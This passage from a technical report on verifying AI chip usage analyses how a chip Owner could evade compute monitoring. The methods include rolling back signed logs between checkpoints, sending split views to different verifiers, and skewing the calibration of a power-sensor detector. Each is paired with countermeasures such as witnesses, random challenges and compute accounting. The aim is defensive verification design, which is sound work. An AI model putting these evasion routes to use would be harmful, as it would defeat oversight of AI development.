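The count has risen from 100 to 130, as it would on a chip that had not been rolled back. But the chip now reports B100 as its head at entry 100, where the Verifier had earlier accepted A100. The two heads differ because the chip wrote entries 81 to 100 twice, with fresh random numbers each time.

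The Owner can't construct a valid consistency proof that B130 extends A100. The proof would include one hash for entries 65–96 and another for entries 97–100, and it would have to reproduce both A100 and B130. It reproduces only A100 if those hashes come from the original log, and only B130 if they come from the restored log.

The Owner might instead put A100, which the chip did sign, into the restored storage, hoping the chip will copy it into its report. The firmware should therefore run the consistency check itself before it signs. The check takes only a few hashes.

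The two checkpoints in the table prove the fork to a third party. In the first, the chip signed A100 as its head at entry 100. In the second, it signed B100 as its head at the same entry. A single log has only one head at each entry. The third party needs the two messages and the chip's public key, but none of the log entries, and does not have to trust the Verifier. (A thief with the chip's private key could forge such a pair. That would be a different offence, and hardly a lesser one.)

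If the second report had contained only B130, the two messages would have proved nothing on their own, because an honest log could have the head A100 at entry 100 and B130 at entry 130. The Verifier would have needed the hashes that connect B100 to B130, and a guilty Owner could refuse to hand them over. *PeerReview* calls a computer "exposed" when someone has proof of its misbehaviour and "suspected" when it fails to answer, and the suspicion ends if an answer arrives. An Owner who blocks the report at entry 130 is suspected but not exposed.

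The restored chip might also report early, say at entry 95. The Verifier sees at once that the log has shrunk, but an outsider might wonder whether the Verifier had swapped the order of the two reports. The Verifier can rule this out by making its random number a hash of the earlier checkpoint and some random data. A report containing that number must have been made after the checkpoint.

Detecting the rollback depends on the Verifier having kept A100. An inspector with only the reports from entries 50 and 130 would find nothing wrong, because B130 is a correct extension of A50. Mih gives the same warning about checking checkpoints offline.

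### Fetching the acknowledged head at start-up

In this example, the restored chip added 50 entries before anyone could notice. The start-up check borrowed from LCM would have stopped it sooner. Angel and colleagues have the restarted program begin the exchange, and on the chip this would go as follows:

1. The chip powers on and loads a log with 80 entries.
2. It generates a random number and asks the Verifier for its acknowledged head.
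3. The Verifier signs a reply containing A100, the count 100 and the chip's random number.
4. The chip finds that its log ends before entry 100 and refuses to compute.

This time the chip has to supply the random number. Otherwise the Owner could replay the Verifier's reply from when A50 was the latest head, and the restored log would pass because it contains A50.

The chip signs nothing new on top of entry 80 in this case, so the log does not fork and there are no conflicting signatures to show anyone. The Verifier learns of the attempt only if the chip sends a signed error message and the Owner lets it through. The Owner can then restore a newer copy of the log and continue. A copy from entry 100 or later would pass the check, even with entries 101 to 160 missing.

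Nimble leaves much less room for this. Its programs register every change of state with an outside ledger, so after a crash the stored copy can be at most one step ahead of the ledger, and the program finishes that step. A chip that reports once an hour can have a log that is an hour ahead of the acknowledged head, so it has to accept any log that contains that head, however many entries follow.

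The fetched head can't be used to repair a damaged log either. Chu and colleagues note that many rollback defences detect old data without being able to recover the new data. Here, the head is only 32 bytes, which is not enough to reconstruct 20 missing entries. An Owner whose disk had really failed would need the Verifier's permission to start a new log.

Since the Owner can block the reply, the Verifier could combine it with something the chip needs. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running, and suggest granting this only after auditors have received evidence of compliance. If the authorisation and the acknowledged head came in one signed message, the Owner could not block one without blocking the other.

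### Reports from ten million chips

If ten million chips each send 200 bytes an hour, the Verifier receives 10,000,000 × 200 × 24 bytes, or 48 gigabytes, a day. A year of checkpoints would take up about 17.5 terabytes. The choice of proof and signature has a large effect on this:

| Sent by each chip every hour | Bytes | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint only | 200 | 48 GB |
| Checkpoint and Merkle proof (31.5 million entries) | 1,032 | 248 GB |
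| Checkpoint and hash-chain proof (3,600 new entries) | 115,400 | 27.7 TB |
| Checkpoint with a 2,420-byte signature, no proof | 2,556 | 613 GB |

The last row uses the smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. No row includes the Verifier's random numbers or receipts.

The Verifier would handle about 2,800 reports a second if they were spread evenly over the hour. Nimble handled around 3,000 writes a second with its data stored in several locations, and each write took about 30 milliseconds. So an existing research system can handle writes at this rate, though Nimble does not check consistency proofs for every chip.

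Batching would reduce the traffic. Each hour, a data centre with 10,000 chips could arrange their checkpoints in a Merkle tree and send only the root, in a signed message of about 200 bytes. A thousand such data centres would send less than 5 megabytes a day in total. Batching is attractive when signatures are large. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design to reduce the overhead of logging website certificates with post-quantum signatures.

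The drawback is that the Verifier no longer holds a signed head from any single chip. The root commits the Owner to a set of 10,000 checkpoints, but it doesn't show that they are genuine or that each one extends the same chip's previous checkpoint. To examine one chip, the Verifier must ask the Owner for that chip's checkpoint and the 14 hashes linking it to the root. If the Owner refuses, the Verifier has grounds for suspicion but no proof of a fork. Each chip must also check that its own checkpoint is in the tree, because otherwise the Owner could leave it out and still show the chip the receipt for the root.

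Spot checks would help, but they can miss a rollback that happens between them. Suppose the Verifier examines a chip on Monday and Friday, and on Thursday the Owner rolls it back to a copy from Tuesday. Friday's head still correctly extends Monday's and conflicts only with Wednesday's, so the Verifier has to ask for every checkpoint in between. Each one takes 648 bytes with its 14 hashes, instead of 200, so batching saves data only if the Verifier never looks at most of the checkpoints. At 48 gigabytes a day, it is simpler to have every chip report individually. A data centre could still forward the individual reports in a single upload, which saves connections and loses no evidence.

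### What the reports reveal

The log head hides the entries only if nobody can guess them. If an entry contained only the number of whole hours a chip ran that day, anyone with its hash could try all 25 possible values. A hash-chain proof gives the Verifier such hashes, and a Merkle proof sometimes does. Each entry therefore needs a long random part that stays secret until an inspector has a reason to open the entry. The random part that stops two entries from being identical can also prevent this guessing.

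A neural network's weights are much harder to guess. Shavit puts the number of possible values for one chip's share of them at far more than 2 to the power of a million. But many models can be downloaded, so if the entry had no random part, a Verifier could hash a public model and find out which chips had run it.

Mih states that a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and the timing of reports. On AI chips, these can reveal a lot about the Owner's work. Suppose each chip adds an entry for every minute of computing, and the entry counts of 10,000 chips start rising together and stop 90 days later. The Verifier can infer that the Owner has probably finished a large training run. Assuming the chips are H100s that achieved 40% of Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations per second, the run used about 3 × 10^25 operations. This information would be useful to a competitor or to a rival government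 with a seat on the treaty body.

Fetching the head at start-up reveals more, because the Verifier learns when each chip restarts and so how often the Owner's machines fail. Certificate Transparency has a similar problem. Educated Guesswork explains that when a browser requests proof about a certificate from a log, it also reveals which website its user is visiting.

Encryption keeps the counts from outsiders but not from the Verifier. Mih allows padding with dummy entries but doesn't define a scheme. A simple one would have the chip add an entry every minute, whether busy or idle. That would make 525,600 entries a year, and the count would show only how long the chip had been switched on. But padding would also prevent the Verifier from using the counts to find chips that were busy when the Owner had declared them idle.

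## Work erased between two checkpoints

In the last example, the Verifier caught the Owner because the restored copy was older than the acknowledged head. A copy made at entry 100 would have been consistent with that head, so the Verifier would not have detected the rollback. Remote checkpoints protect a log only up to the acknowledged head, and the Owner can erase any later entries without being caught.

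### A chip restored to entry 100

Suppose the chip adds one log entry per minute of computing, restarts take no time, and the Verifier's receipt for A100 arrives at noon. The receipt passes through the Owner's network, so the Owner knows when it arrives and copies the chip's storage at that moment. From noon to 1 p.m. the chip runs a forbidden job, and its log reaches entry 160. The Owner then cuts the power, restores the copy and restarts the chip, which does permitted work for half an hour. At 1:30 p.m. the chip reports a new head, C130, at entry 130.

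The Verifier asks for the chip's head at entry 100 and receives A100, the expected value. The consistency proof is also valid, because C130 extends A100. The original entries 101 to 160 are an unreported branch, meaning they were made after the acknowledged head and erased before the next checkpoint. The log has forked, as with the toy heads 816 and 811, but the Verifier never received A160, so it has no head that conflicts with C130.

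The Owner also keeps the results. Restoring the log changes only the log, so the weights from the hidden hour stay on the Owner's disks. Developers already save weights regularly to avoid losing a whole training run in a crash. After the next receipt, the Owner can load the saved weights and train for another hidden hour. The Owner could complete a run lasting months in pieces that each fit between two reports.

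### Truncation attacks on ordinary logs

Papers on secure logging call any deletion of the latest entries a truncation attack, whether or not the machine keeps writing to the shortened log. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found this weakness in a well-known design in which a machine occasionally sends its log to a trusted server. Entries already on the server were safe, but an intruder could delete any that the machine had not yet sent. The server could detect this only if the machine wrote entries at a fixed rate, so that the expected number was known. Ma and Tsudik considered this wasteful, because most systems log events when they happen.

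In their own remedy, the machine holds a secret key and one authentication tag for the whole log. For each new entry, it computes a code from the entry and the key, and hashes this code into the tag. It then replaces the key with a one-way function of itself, and erases the old key and tag. An intruder who breaks in at entry 160 finds the tag for all 160 entries. To pass off the first 100 as the complete log, the intruder would need the tag as it stood at entry 100, which the machine has erased.

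Changing the key over time and combining the tags protects a log against truncation by an attacker who arrives late. The Owner of an AI chip is there from the start. If the chip stores the tag and key outside itself, the Owner can copy them at entry 100 and restore them later to erase the entries that followed. Nitro, the logging system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), also uses these methods against truncation, so an Owner who could copy its entire earlier state would defeat it in the same way.

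*Accountability of Things* (2023), which covers logs from smart devices, relies on outsiders. The client in each interaction requests a receipt for the log entry, and auditors collect the receipts. At least one honest auditor has to see them all. For an AI chip, the client is the Owner, who would not want a receipt for a forbidden job. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) instead records past Merkle roots at known entry counts, so that a verifier can tell when a log has become too short. Each recorded root is essentially a checkpoint, so this method also misses entries that are added and erased after the latest one.

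*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) describes the closest match to the Owner's attack. The attacker watches the log as it grows, rewinds it to an earlier state and then crashes the machine. An ordinary crash also loses recent entries that the machine hadn't finished saving, so the verifier has to tolerate some loss at the end of a log. Avizheh and colleagues argue that if a logging system cannot reliably protect its own state, a rewind can look just like an ordinary crash.

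They reduce the risk with a second key, which changes at random entries, and a small protected memory for the current keys. Suppose the second key changes once every 20 entries on average, and an honest crash can lose up to 20 entries. By their formula, an attacker who deletes 60 entries beyond those 20, without altering the key, succeeds with probability at most 0.95^60 × 1/2, or about 2%. This limit holds only if the attacker has no copy of the earlier key, which a chip that keeps its keys in the Owner's storage can't ensure.

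A stronger storage guarantee wouldn't necessarily help. Chu and colleagues call a program rollback-resistant if it always recovers from an attack to a state it could have reached without one. If a chip saves its log only when it sends a checkpoint, an accidental power cut at entry 160 would return it to entry 100, so the Owner's restored state would satisfy the definition.

### Why log heads alone set no limit

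Even with hourly reports, the Owner could hide far more than an hour of work by erasing some in every interval. The Owner could spend 50 minutes of each hour on hidden work, restore the log, do permitted work for 10 minutes and report on time. After a day, the Owner would have done 20 hours of hidden computing and sent the Verifier 24 valid reports.

A limit in the firmware doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the firmware stops the chip after 60 minutes of computing without a receipt. If it keeps the count of minutes in working memory, the count goes back to zero when the power goes off. If it keeps the count in the Owner's storage, the Owner can restore an earlier count along with the log. In either case, the Owner can run the chip for 59 minutes, restart it from the same copy, and repeat this as many times as needed without sending any reports. When the chip reports a month later, its log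 may be only ten entries longer.

This works whenever the chip is allowed to start and compute without contacting anyone and keeps nothing when it loses power. At start-up, its only record of its past is what the Owner has loaded, so it can't detect whether it is starting from the copy at entry 100 for the first time or the five-hundredth. The heads it sends would be equally valid whether the Owner had erased a month of work or none, so log heads alone set no upper limit on how much the Owner can hide.

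However, the Owner cannot recover the time spent on the erased work, because a chip can work on only one branch at a time. Between noon and 1:30 p.m., 90 minutes passed on the Verifier's clock, but the log accounts for only 30. The missing 60 minutes are the Verifier's only evidence of the erased work, and a chip that was switched off for an hour would leave the same gap.

### Contact at every start

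The most direct remedy is to make the start-up check compulsory, so that the chip can't work until it receives a response from the Verifier. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests the same for chips that have no secure memory for recording used licences. Each time the chip starts, it sends a fresh request for the regulator to sign. Once the request is signed, the chip can perform a set number of operations before it must send another.

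*Fidelius* (2018), a design that protects users' secrets when their browser is compromised, offers a precedent. A server keeps a revision number for the data stored on the user's machine and sends it to the protected program after attestation. If the stored data doesn't match that number, someone has deleted it or restored an old version. But the revision number goes up with every change to the data, while an AI chip would report only at intervals.

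Start-up contact can still reveal more than the last acknowledged head. Suppose the Verifier also sends the next number in a sequence at each start, and the chip writes this number into its log. The hidden job from noon ran under start number 7. At 1 p.m. the Owner restores the copy from entry 100, and the chip has to request number 8. If the Owner runs a second hidden job under number 8 and then restores the same copy again, the chip has to request number 9. The log now jumps from 7 to 9. The Verifier issued number 8 but has never seen an entry containing it, so it knows that the chip started and that the record of that start is gone.

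Issuing an allowance for each start would also limit the chip's total work. In Petrie's off-switch design, the allowance falls by one with every operation, and the chip halts at zero. If each allowance covered 60 minutes, the Verifier would know that the chip had done no more than 60 minutes of work per allowance issued. The actual total might be much lower for innocent reasons, such as crashes. The Verifier could not distinguish a chip that crashed after two minutes from one that worked for 59 minutes and lost its log.

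Remote checkpointing makes the chip depend on a connection. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But if a chip can work for days on one licence, the Owner can erase days of work at a time.

### Announcing work in advance

The chip could instead report a job before running it. It would send a signed notice with the job's maximum running time and a hash of its code and data, and the firmware would start the job only after a receipt arrived. The Verifier would learn at noon that the job was about to begin. When the log at 1:30 p.m. did not show that job, the Owner would have to explain what happened to it.

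Hardware counters have a similar difficulty with crashes. Brandenburger and colleagues describe a program that raises its counter and then crashes before the machine has finished saving. After restarting, the program's saved state doesn't match the counter, so it may report a rollback even though the server is honest. Some systems avoid this by replaying the interrupted operation, but that works only if the operation gives the same output every time. Shavit expects that large training runs will not be perfectly reproducible, so an Owner whose announced job really crashed might not be able to recreate the missing entries exactly.

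The Verifier would learn from the notice what the Owner meant to run and for how long at most, but not how far the job got. The notice is useful for a training run with a clear beginning and end, but much less useful for a chip used to answer users' questions for months as a single job, because it might be the only notice the Verifier receives all year.

### Challenges at random times

An Owner who knows when the next report is due can restore the log just before it. The Verifier can take away this advantage by asking at unpredictable times. Suppose it sends a random number at 12:37 p.m. and asks for the chip's current head within seconds. The chip is in the middle of the hidden job, at entry 137. If the Owner lets the challenge through, the chip signs A137, and the Owner can no longer erase the first 37 minutes. The Owner could instead cut the power and restore entry 100, but the chip would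 have to restart before answering. If the Owner blocks the challenge, the Verifier will know that the 12:37 answer is missing.

The deadline for the chip's answer has to be shorter than the fastest possible restart and longer than ordinary network delays. An Owner would try to make restarts fast. The chip could guard against this by including in each answer the time since it last started, because a chip that started eight seconds ago could have just lost its log.

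Baker and colleagues suggest a related check, in which randomly timed queries with fast replies confirm that a chip is still running the approved firmware. They note that this may not suit data centres that are cut off from outside networks for security. Shavit mentions that a central server could trigger the weight snapshots, but points out that the Owner could swap in fake weights before passing the signal on. A challenge for the log head has the same weakness if there is no deadline for the reply.

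A challenge can also test whether a chip is busy. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, evaluated this for machines with untrusted firmware. Their challenger sends a GPU a fresh puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the average time is too long, the GPU may be sharing its capacity with other work. This could expose a hidden job even if the chip kept no log. But the researchers present these timings as rough indicators, not proof, and some of the puzzles use a lot of power. The puzzles also take up computing time the Owner has paid for.

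A short job can fit between two challenges, and the chance of this depends on how often the Verifier sends them. An Owner can also avoid the whole scheme by declaring that the chip is switched off, since a chip without power can't answer challenges.

### Accounting for the missing time

The Verifier can learn from gaps in the log only if the log also covers idle time. The padding that hides how busy a chip is also serves this purpose, because it adds entries when the chip is idle. Ma and Tsudik thought this kind of fixed-rate logging wasteful, but writing one small entry a minute uses very little of an AI chip's resources. If a padded chip's log has only 30 entries for a 90-minute period, either the chip was off for an hour or someone erased an hour of entries.

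This requires a reliable timer on the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, could fit extra work into each logged hour. *Near-Term Enforcement* notes that AI chips probably contain several clocks, which the firmware could compare.

An Owner's claim that a chip was off has to be verified. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a treaty regime in which the parties switch off any hardware whose use they can't verify. Even then, someone has to check continuously that the hardware stays off.

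The same comparison can cover a whole data centre. In compute accounting, the Verifier works out the total computing the chips did and checks how much of it the declared work accounts for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They consider this hard to show with most methods of classifying chip activity.

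*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report each customer's computing:

Computing (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The companies would take their figures from allocation logs and billing records and report twice a year. These reports could expose a customer who uses too much, but they would do little to expose a company hiding its own work, because billing records wouldn't cover that work.

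A Verifier without trustworthy chip timers has to work backwards from the declared jobs, and the result depends heavily on utilization, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. For example, 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, might be on for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The Owner declares work that needed 10^24 operations, and the Verifier confirms this.

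| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 694,000 | 26,000 |
| 50% | 556,000 | 164,000 |

The second remainder is equivalent to 228 of the chips working in secret all month. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization so that the Verifier doesn't overlook hidden work, but this gives an honest Owner with inefficient software more to explain. A dishonest Owner could pad its declared jobs, for example by claiming to have run the same work more often than it did.

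Sensors can help detect work erased between two checkpoints. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a model only to the permitted activities, idling and two stages of answering prompts, so that it would flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

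In the example, the Verifier's task would be easier still, because the restored log has no entries between noon and 1 p.m. and the Owner therefore has to say that the chip was off. A sensor reading showing that the chip drew current throughout that hour would contradict the Owner's claim, whatever the chip was computing.

The method can also fail without any sign. The model needs recordings of permitted work, and the Owner controls the chip while the Verifier makes them. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected the training that was best hidden among other work. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. An alarm shows only that the work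 was undeclared, and the work might not have been training.

### Four ways to show that no record is missing

Baker and colleagues ask how a Verifier could know that an Owner had not quietly deleted any workload certificates. They list four options, which could be combined. The table applies each to the log that the Owner restored to entry 100.

| Option | What it requires | What the Verifier would find at 1:30 p.m. |
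|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | A count on the chip that the Owner cannot reset | The chip has made 190 entries, but the log has 130 |
| Continuously powered memory | Uninterrupted power | The chip has lost the Verifier's password |
| Compute accounting | A reliable total of chip-hours | No entries for 60 of the 90 minutes |
| Confirmation of receipt | Regular contact with the Verifier | An overdue receipt, if the allowed time was under an hour |

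With secure storage, the chip counts the certificates it has produced, including any in progress, and sends the count with a random number from the Verifier and a signature. This requires some memory that survives a power cut, but far less than storing log heads would. Counting one certificate a day for five years would take about 1,800 antifuses, within the 2,000 that Petrie's design allows. Counting one an hour would take about 44,000. The Owner might also disable the voltage that writes the antifuses, so the chip should write the antifuse and check it before starting the work.

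The second option needs no permanent memory. When the chip starts, the Verifier sends it an encrypted password, which the chip keeps in its working memory and returns later. The Owner has to cut the power to erase the chip's log, which also erases the password, so a chip that can still return the password has not been rolled back since receiving it. As in the start-up check, the Verifier's message has to include a fresh random number from the chip, or the Owner could replay the message after a restart. The chip could also report how long it has been running, as in its answers to random challenges.

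The third option is compute accounting, in which the chip attaches the number of chip-hours to each certificate. The Owner can then account for all the computing only by handing over every certificate. Baker and colleagues assume here that the Verifier knows how many chips there are and that the Owner claims to have run nearly all of them almost continuously. An Owner who says that a third of the chips were off can evade the check unless someone can verify that claim.

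In the fourth option, chips regularly share their certificates and lose some of their functions if no confirmation arrives in time. Baker and colleagues class this as a form of offline licensing. A restart resets the timer, which is the same loophole as in the 60-minute firmware limit. The chip must therefore start restricted and stay that way until the Verifier's confirmation arrives, just as Petrie's chips start with an allowance of zero.

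*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes a storage system in which machines that have lost their state recover it from the others, without permanent memory or hardware counters. It tolerates rollbacks on any number of machines, provided they don't happen too often. Chips in a data centre could similarly store each other's latest log heads. If a single chip restarted with an old log, comparing it with another chip's record would soon reveal the rollback. But the Owner controls the power to the whole building and can switch all the chips off together.

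## Comparing what different recipients were told

A chip may have more than one Verifier. Its vendor might want reports before renewing a computing allowance, and a regulator might want them to look for undeclared training. If the two never compare what they receive, the Owner can keep two branches of the log and send a different one to each. Engineers have studied this attack most closely on public logs of website certificates, where the recipients are browsers that have no easy way to contact one another.

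### Certificate Transparency and the split view

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so a single careless or corrupt authority can enable someone to impersonate a site. Certificate Transparency makes such misuse visible by having authorities submit each certificate to public logs, which are Merkle trees like the one a chip could use. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the major browsers reject certificates without such promises. Monitors download the new entries and warn website owners about certificates they never ordered. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes how rogue certificates from the authority Symantec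 were found in these logs.

In a split view, the log's operator keeps two trees and shows the victim's browser the one that contains the rogue certificate and the website's owner the one that doesn't. Each tree only grows, so it passes every consistency check its own audience runs. For this reason, the IETF states in version 2.0 of the standard that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is gossip, in which recipients compare the log heads they have received.

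### Two branches for two Verifiers

On a chip, the attack might go as follows. The vendor and the regulator have both accepted A80, the head at entry 80. The Owner copies the storage, runs a forbidden job until the log reaches entry 160, and reports A160 to the vendor, who renews the allowance. The Owner then restores the copy, runs permitted work up to entry 130 and reports B130 to the regulator. Both logs correctly extend A80. From then on, the Owner swaps the storage before each report. (If the logs also cover idle time, each will have gaps where the other was growing.)

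If the vendor and the regulator now compare heads, they still have no proof, because the heads have different entry counts and the Owner can refuse to supply a consistency proof. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) describe the same problem for website logs in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*.

This gap would close if each Verifier sent the chip the other's last accepted entry count along with its own. The vendor would ask for the heads at entries 160 and 130, and the chip would sign both in one report. If the Owner has loaded the vendor's branch, the chip signs A130, which contradicts the regulator's B130. If the Owner has loaded the regulator's branch, the chip either signs B160, which contradicts A160, or has no entry 160. This adds 40 bytes to the report for each extra Verifier.

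### Gossip between browsers

Chuat and colleagues designed what they believed were the first gossip protocols for certificate logs. Since browsers can't easily contact each other, they exchange messages through the websites they visit. A browser attaches a signed log head to its request, and the website attaches one to its reply. In the simpler design, each side asks the log for a proof that the head with more entries extends the other, then keeps the larger head. In the other design, each message contains two heads and the proof linking them, so the recipient rarely needs to contact the log.

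The simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, based on a day of real connections from the Swiss university network. About 2.5 million browsers, one in a thousand, took part, along with 287 popular websites. The log issued a new head every two hours.

| | Heads only | Heads with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra requests to the log, as a share of secure connections | 8.58% | 0.0058% |
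| Browsers with the newest head | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Browsers with a head from the last 24 hours | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Sending the proofs cut the extra requests more than a thousandfold, and heads spread almost as well. Even when google.com was the only participating website, about two-thirds of the browsers had a head from the last day. But the simulation measured only how far honest heads spread, not how soon a false one was detected.

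*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls et al., 2018) moves the checking from browsers to the network. Routers and switches copy any signed heads that pass through them. A separate machine later requests consistency proofs from the log over a route that hides which network the request came from, so the log's operator doesn't know which history to show.

To estimate coverage, they traced routes over 20 days from about 3,500 networks to two servers, one belonging to Google and the other to the Nordic research network NORDUnet. If the 32 largest networks on the Internet had copied heads, they would have covered 31.6% of the measured address space on routes to Google and 58.1% on routes to NORDUnet. Routes changed little from day to day, so an attacker who found an unprotected victim could probably have relied on the victim staying unprotected for weeks. The method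 also needs browsers to fetch heads without encryption, and it cannot protect a victim whose entire connection the attacker controls.

Most of these obstacles don't apply to AI chips. The recipients are a few organisations that know each other's addresses, and the Owner doesn't control the communication lines between them. A vendor and a regulator could exchange the latest 200-byte checkpoint from each of ten million chips once a day. That comes to 2 gigabytes, so getting them to agree to the exchange is harder than sending the data.

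Even then, the heads would show only that a fork exists. Treitz and Künnemann modelled gossip with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols automatically. In their model, an honest monitor could correctly blame a log operator for a split view but couldn't tell whether a certificate authority was also guilty, because the gossip messages contained heads and no certificates. Similarly, A130 and B130 prove that the chip has two histories but don't show what it computed in either.

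### Witnesses

Gossip exposes a split view after the recipients have already accepted the conflicting heads. Witnesses can stop it earlier. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log head only if it extends the last one it saw. In the protocol from Meiklejohn and colleagues, it works like this:

1. The log's server sends its new signed head to every witness.
2. Each witness replies with the newest head it has stored, and the server returns a consistency proof between the two.
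3. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new head and will countersign it for anyone who asks.
4. The recipient collects countersignatures, and accepts the head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The witnesses never need to contact one another. In simulations with a 100-millisecond delay on every message, enough witnesses accepted a new head in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds. The slowest setting had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest and the rest often offline, so the server had to keep trying. Collecting the countersignatures took another 0.2 seconds.

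A witness for AI chips would need only modest equipment, since it never receives the log entries. It would store 48 bytes per chip (an identity, an entry count and a head), or 480 megabytes for ten million chips. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about 184 microseconds to check a signature, 6 to check a consistency proof and 90 to sign. At those speeds, handling 2,800 reports a second would keep one processor core busy about 78% of the time.

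### How many witnesses must misbehave

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a head needs *k* countersignatures to pass. For both branches of a fork to pass, the Owner needs *k* countersignatures on each, or 2*k* in total. With only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both branches. An honest witness would never do this, because neither branch extends the other, so both branches can pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses misbehave.

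With *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, the minimum is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. Suppose witnesses 1 to 5 have countersigned A130. The Owner can get witnesses 6 and 7 to countersign B130 honestly if they haven't yet seen anything after entry 80. The other three countersignatures must come from witnesses who already signed A130.

Raising *k* makes forks harder to pass, but it also makes it easier to block an honest report, because *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough. For seven witnesses:

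| Countersignatures required | Misbehaving witnesses needed to pass both branches | Refusals needed to block an honest report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring five signatures is the balanced choice, and it matches the rule Meiklejohn and colleagues use for up to two dishonest witnesses out of seven. However, if two witnesses refuse to sign anything, all five honest ones must be online. If each is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be online for only about 95% of reports, and the chip will have to resend the rest. Resending is acceptable if the chip keeps computing while it waits.

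Misbehaviour here includes honest mistakes. If a witness restores its records from an old backup, it can lose the record of signing A130 and then sign B130, much like the voting server in *Chimera* that loses its record of a vote. Witnesses therefore need rollback protection too, although unlike the Owner, they want it to work.

The arithmetic also assumes that all recipients rely on the same witnesses. Suppose the vendor relies on witnesses 1 to 7 and the regulator on witnesses 8 to 14. The Owner shows A130 to the first group and B130 to the second. All fourteen can sign honestly, because none sees both branches, and each Verifier gets a full set of countersignatures. Niels, a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures on software, pointed out in 2022 that with disjoint sets of witnesses, a log could show two completely different trees without anyone noticing.

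A partial overlap may not help either. If each Verifier requires five countersignatures from its own seven witnesses and the two groups share *m* witnesses, there are 14 − *m* witnesses altogether, so at least 10 − (14 − *m*), or *m* − 4, must misbehave. With four shared witnesses, none has to misbehave, and with five, a single dishonest one might be enough.

### What is in use in 2026

Dahlberg and colleagues found no gossip mechanism in wide use in 2018. The IETF had worked on a specification but abandoned it, and according to Educated Guesswork, no browser was known to have implemented gossip. In February 2026, *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) still described gossip for Certificate Transparency as neither standardised nor deployed.

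Browsers instead require promises from at least two logs with different operators, out of the seven or eight logs they trust. In their September 2026 survey of the major browsers, Treitz and Künnemann found none that checks for itself whether a certificate is in the log. Chrome does send a random sample of promises to Google for checking. If it samples each connection with probability *p*, and an attacker uses rogue certificates on *n* connections, the chance of at least one check is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 connections and 63% after 100. Everyone then depends on Google to check honestly.

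Witnesses have made more progress. Sigsum uses them, and the *tlog witness* specification gives public logs a common way to request countersignatures. Browsers may soon rely on them too, through Merkle Tree Certificates, in which each certificate authority keeps its own log and outside parties countersign it. A browser would accept a certificate only with countersignatures from parties it trusts, though it could fetch some of those countersignatures in advance. The design, by Benjamin and colleagues, was still a draft in May 2026, but ZoTrus, a certificate company, reports that Google had already tried it on live traffic in Chrome and planned to invite log operators to join in early 2027.

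In CTng, each monitor forwards every new log head to the others, waits for a set time, and signs only if no conflicting head has arrived. Two conflicting heads are proof of misbehaviour. The prototype from Kong and colleagues ran with 32 monitors and tolerated 8 faulty ones, but it needs only 9 signatures on a head. By the quorum formula, 2 × 9 − 32 is negative, so two groups of nine may share no monitors. The protection therefore comes from forwarding, which depends on messages between honest monitors arriving on time. Rival governments might prefer a larger quorum, which still works if someone cuts communication between monitors.

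*Fortress* (October 2026) proposes replacing the usual bulletin board or gossip network with users' existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app.

### Two logs that contradicted themselves

Even without gossip between browsers, monitors have caught certificate logs signing conflicting heads. *How CT Logs Fail* explains that monitors do this by keeping old heads and comparing them with the certificates they download.

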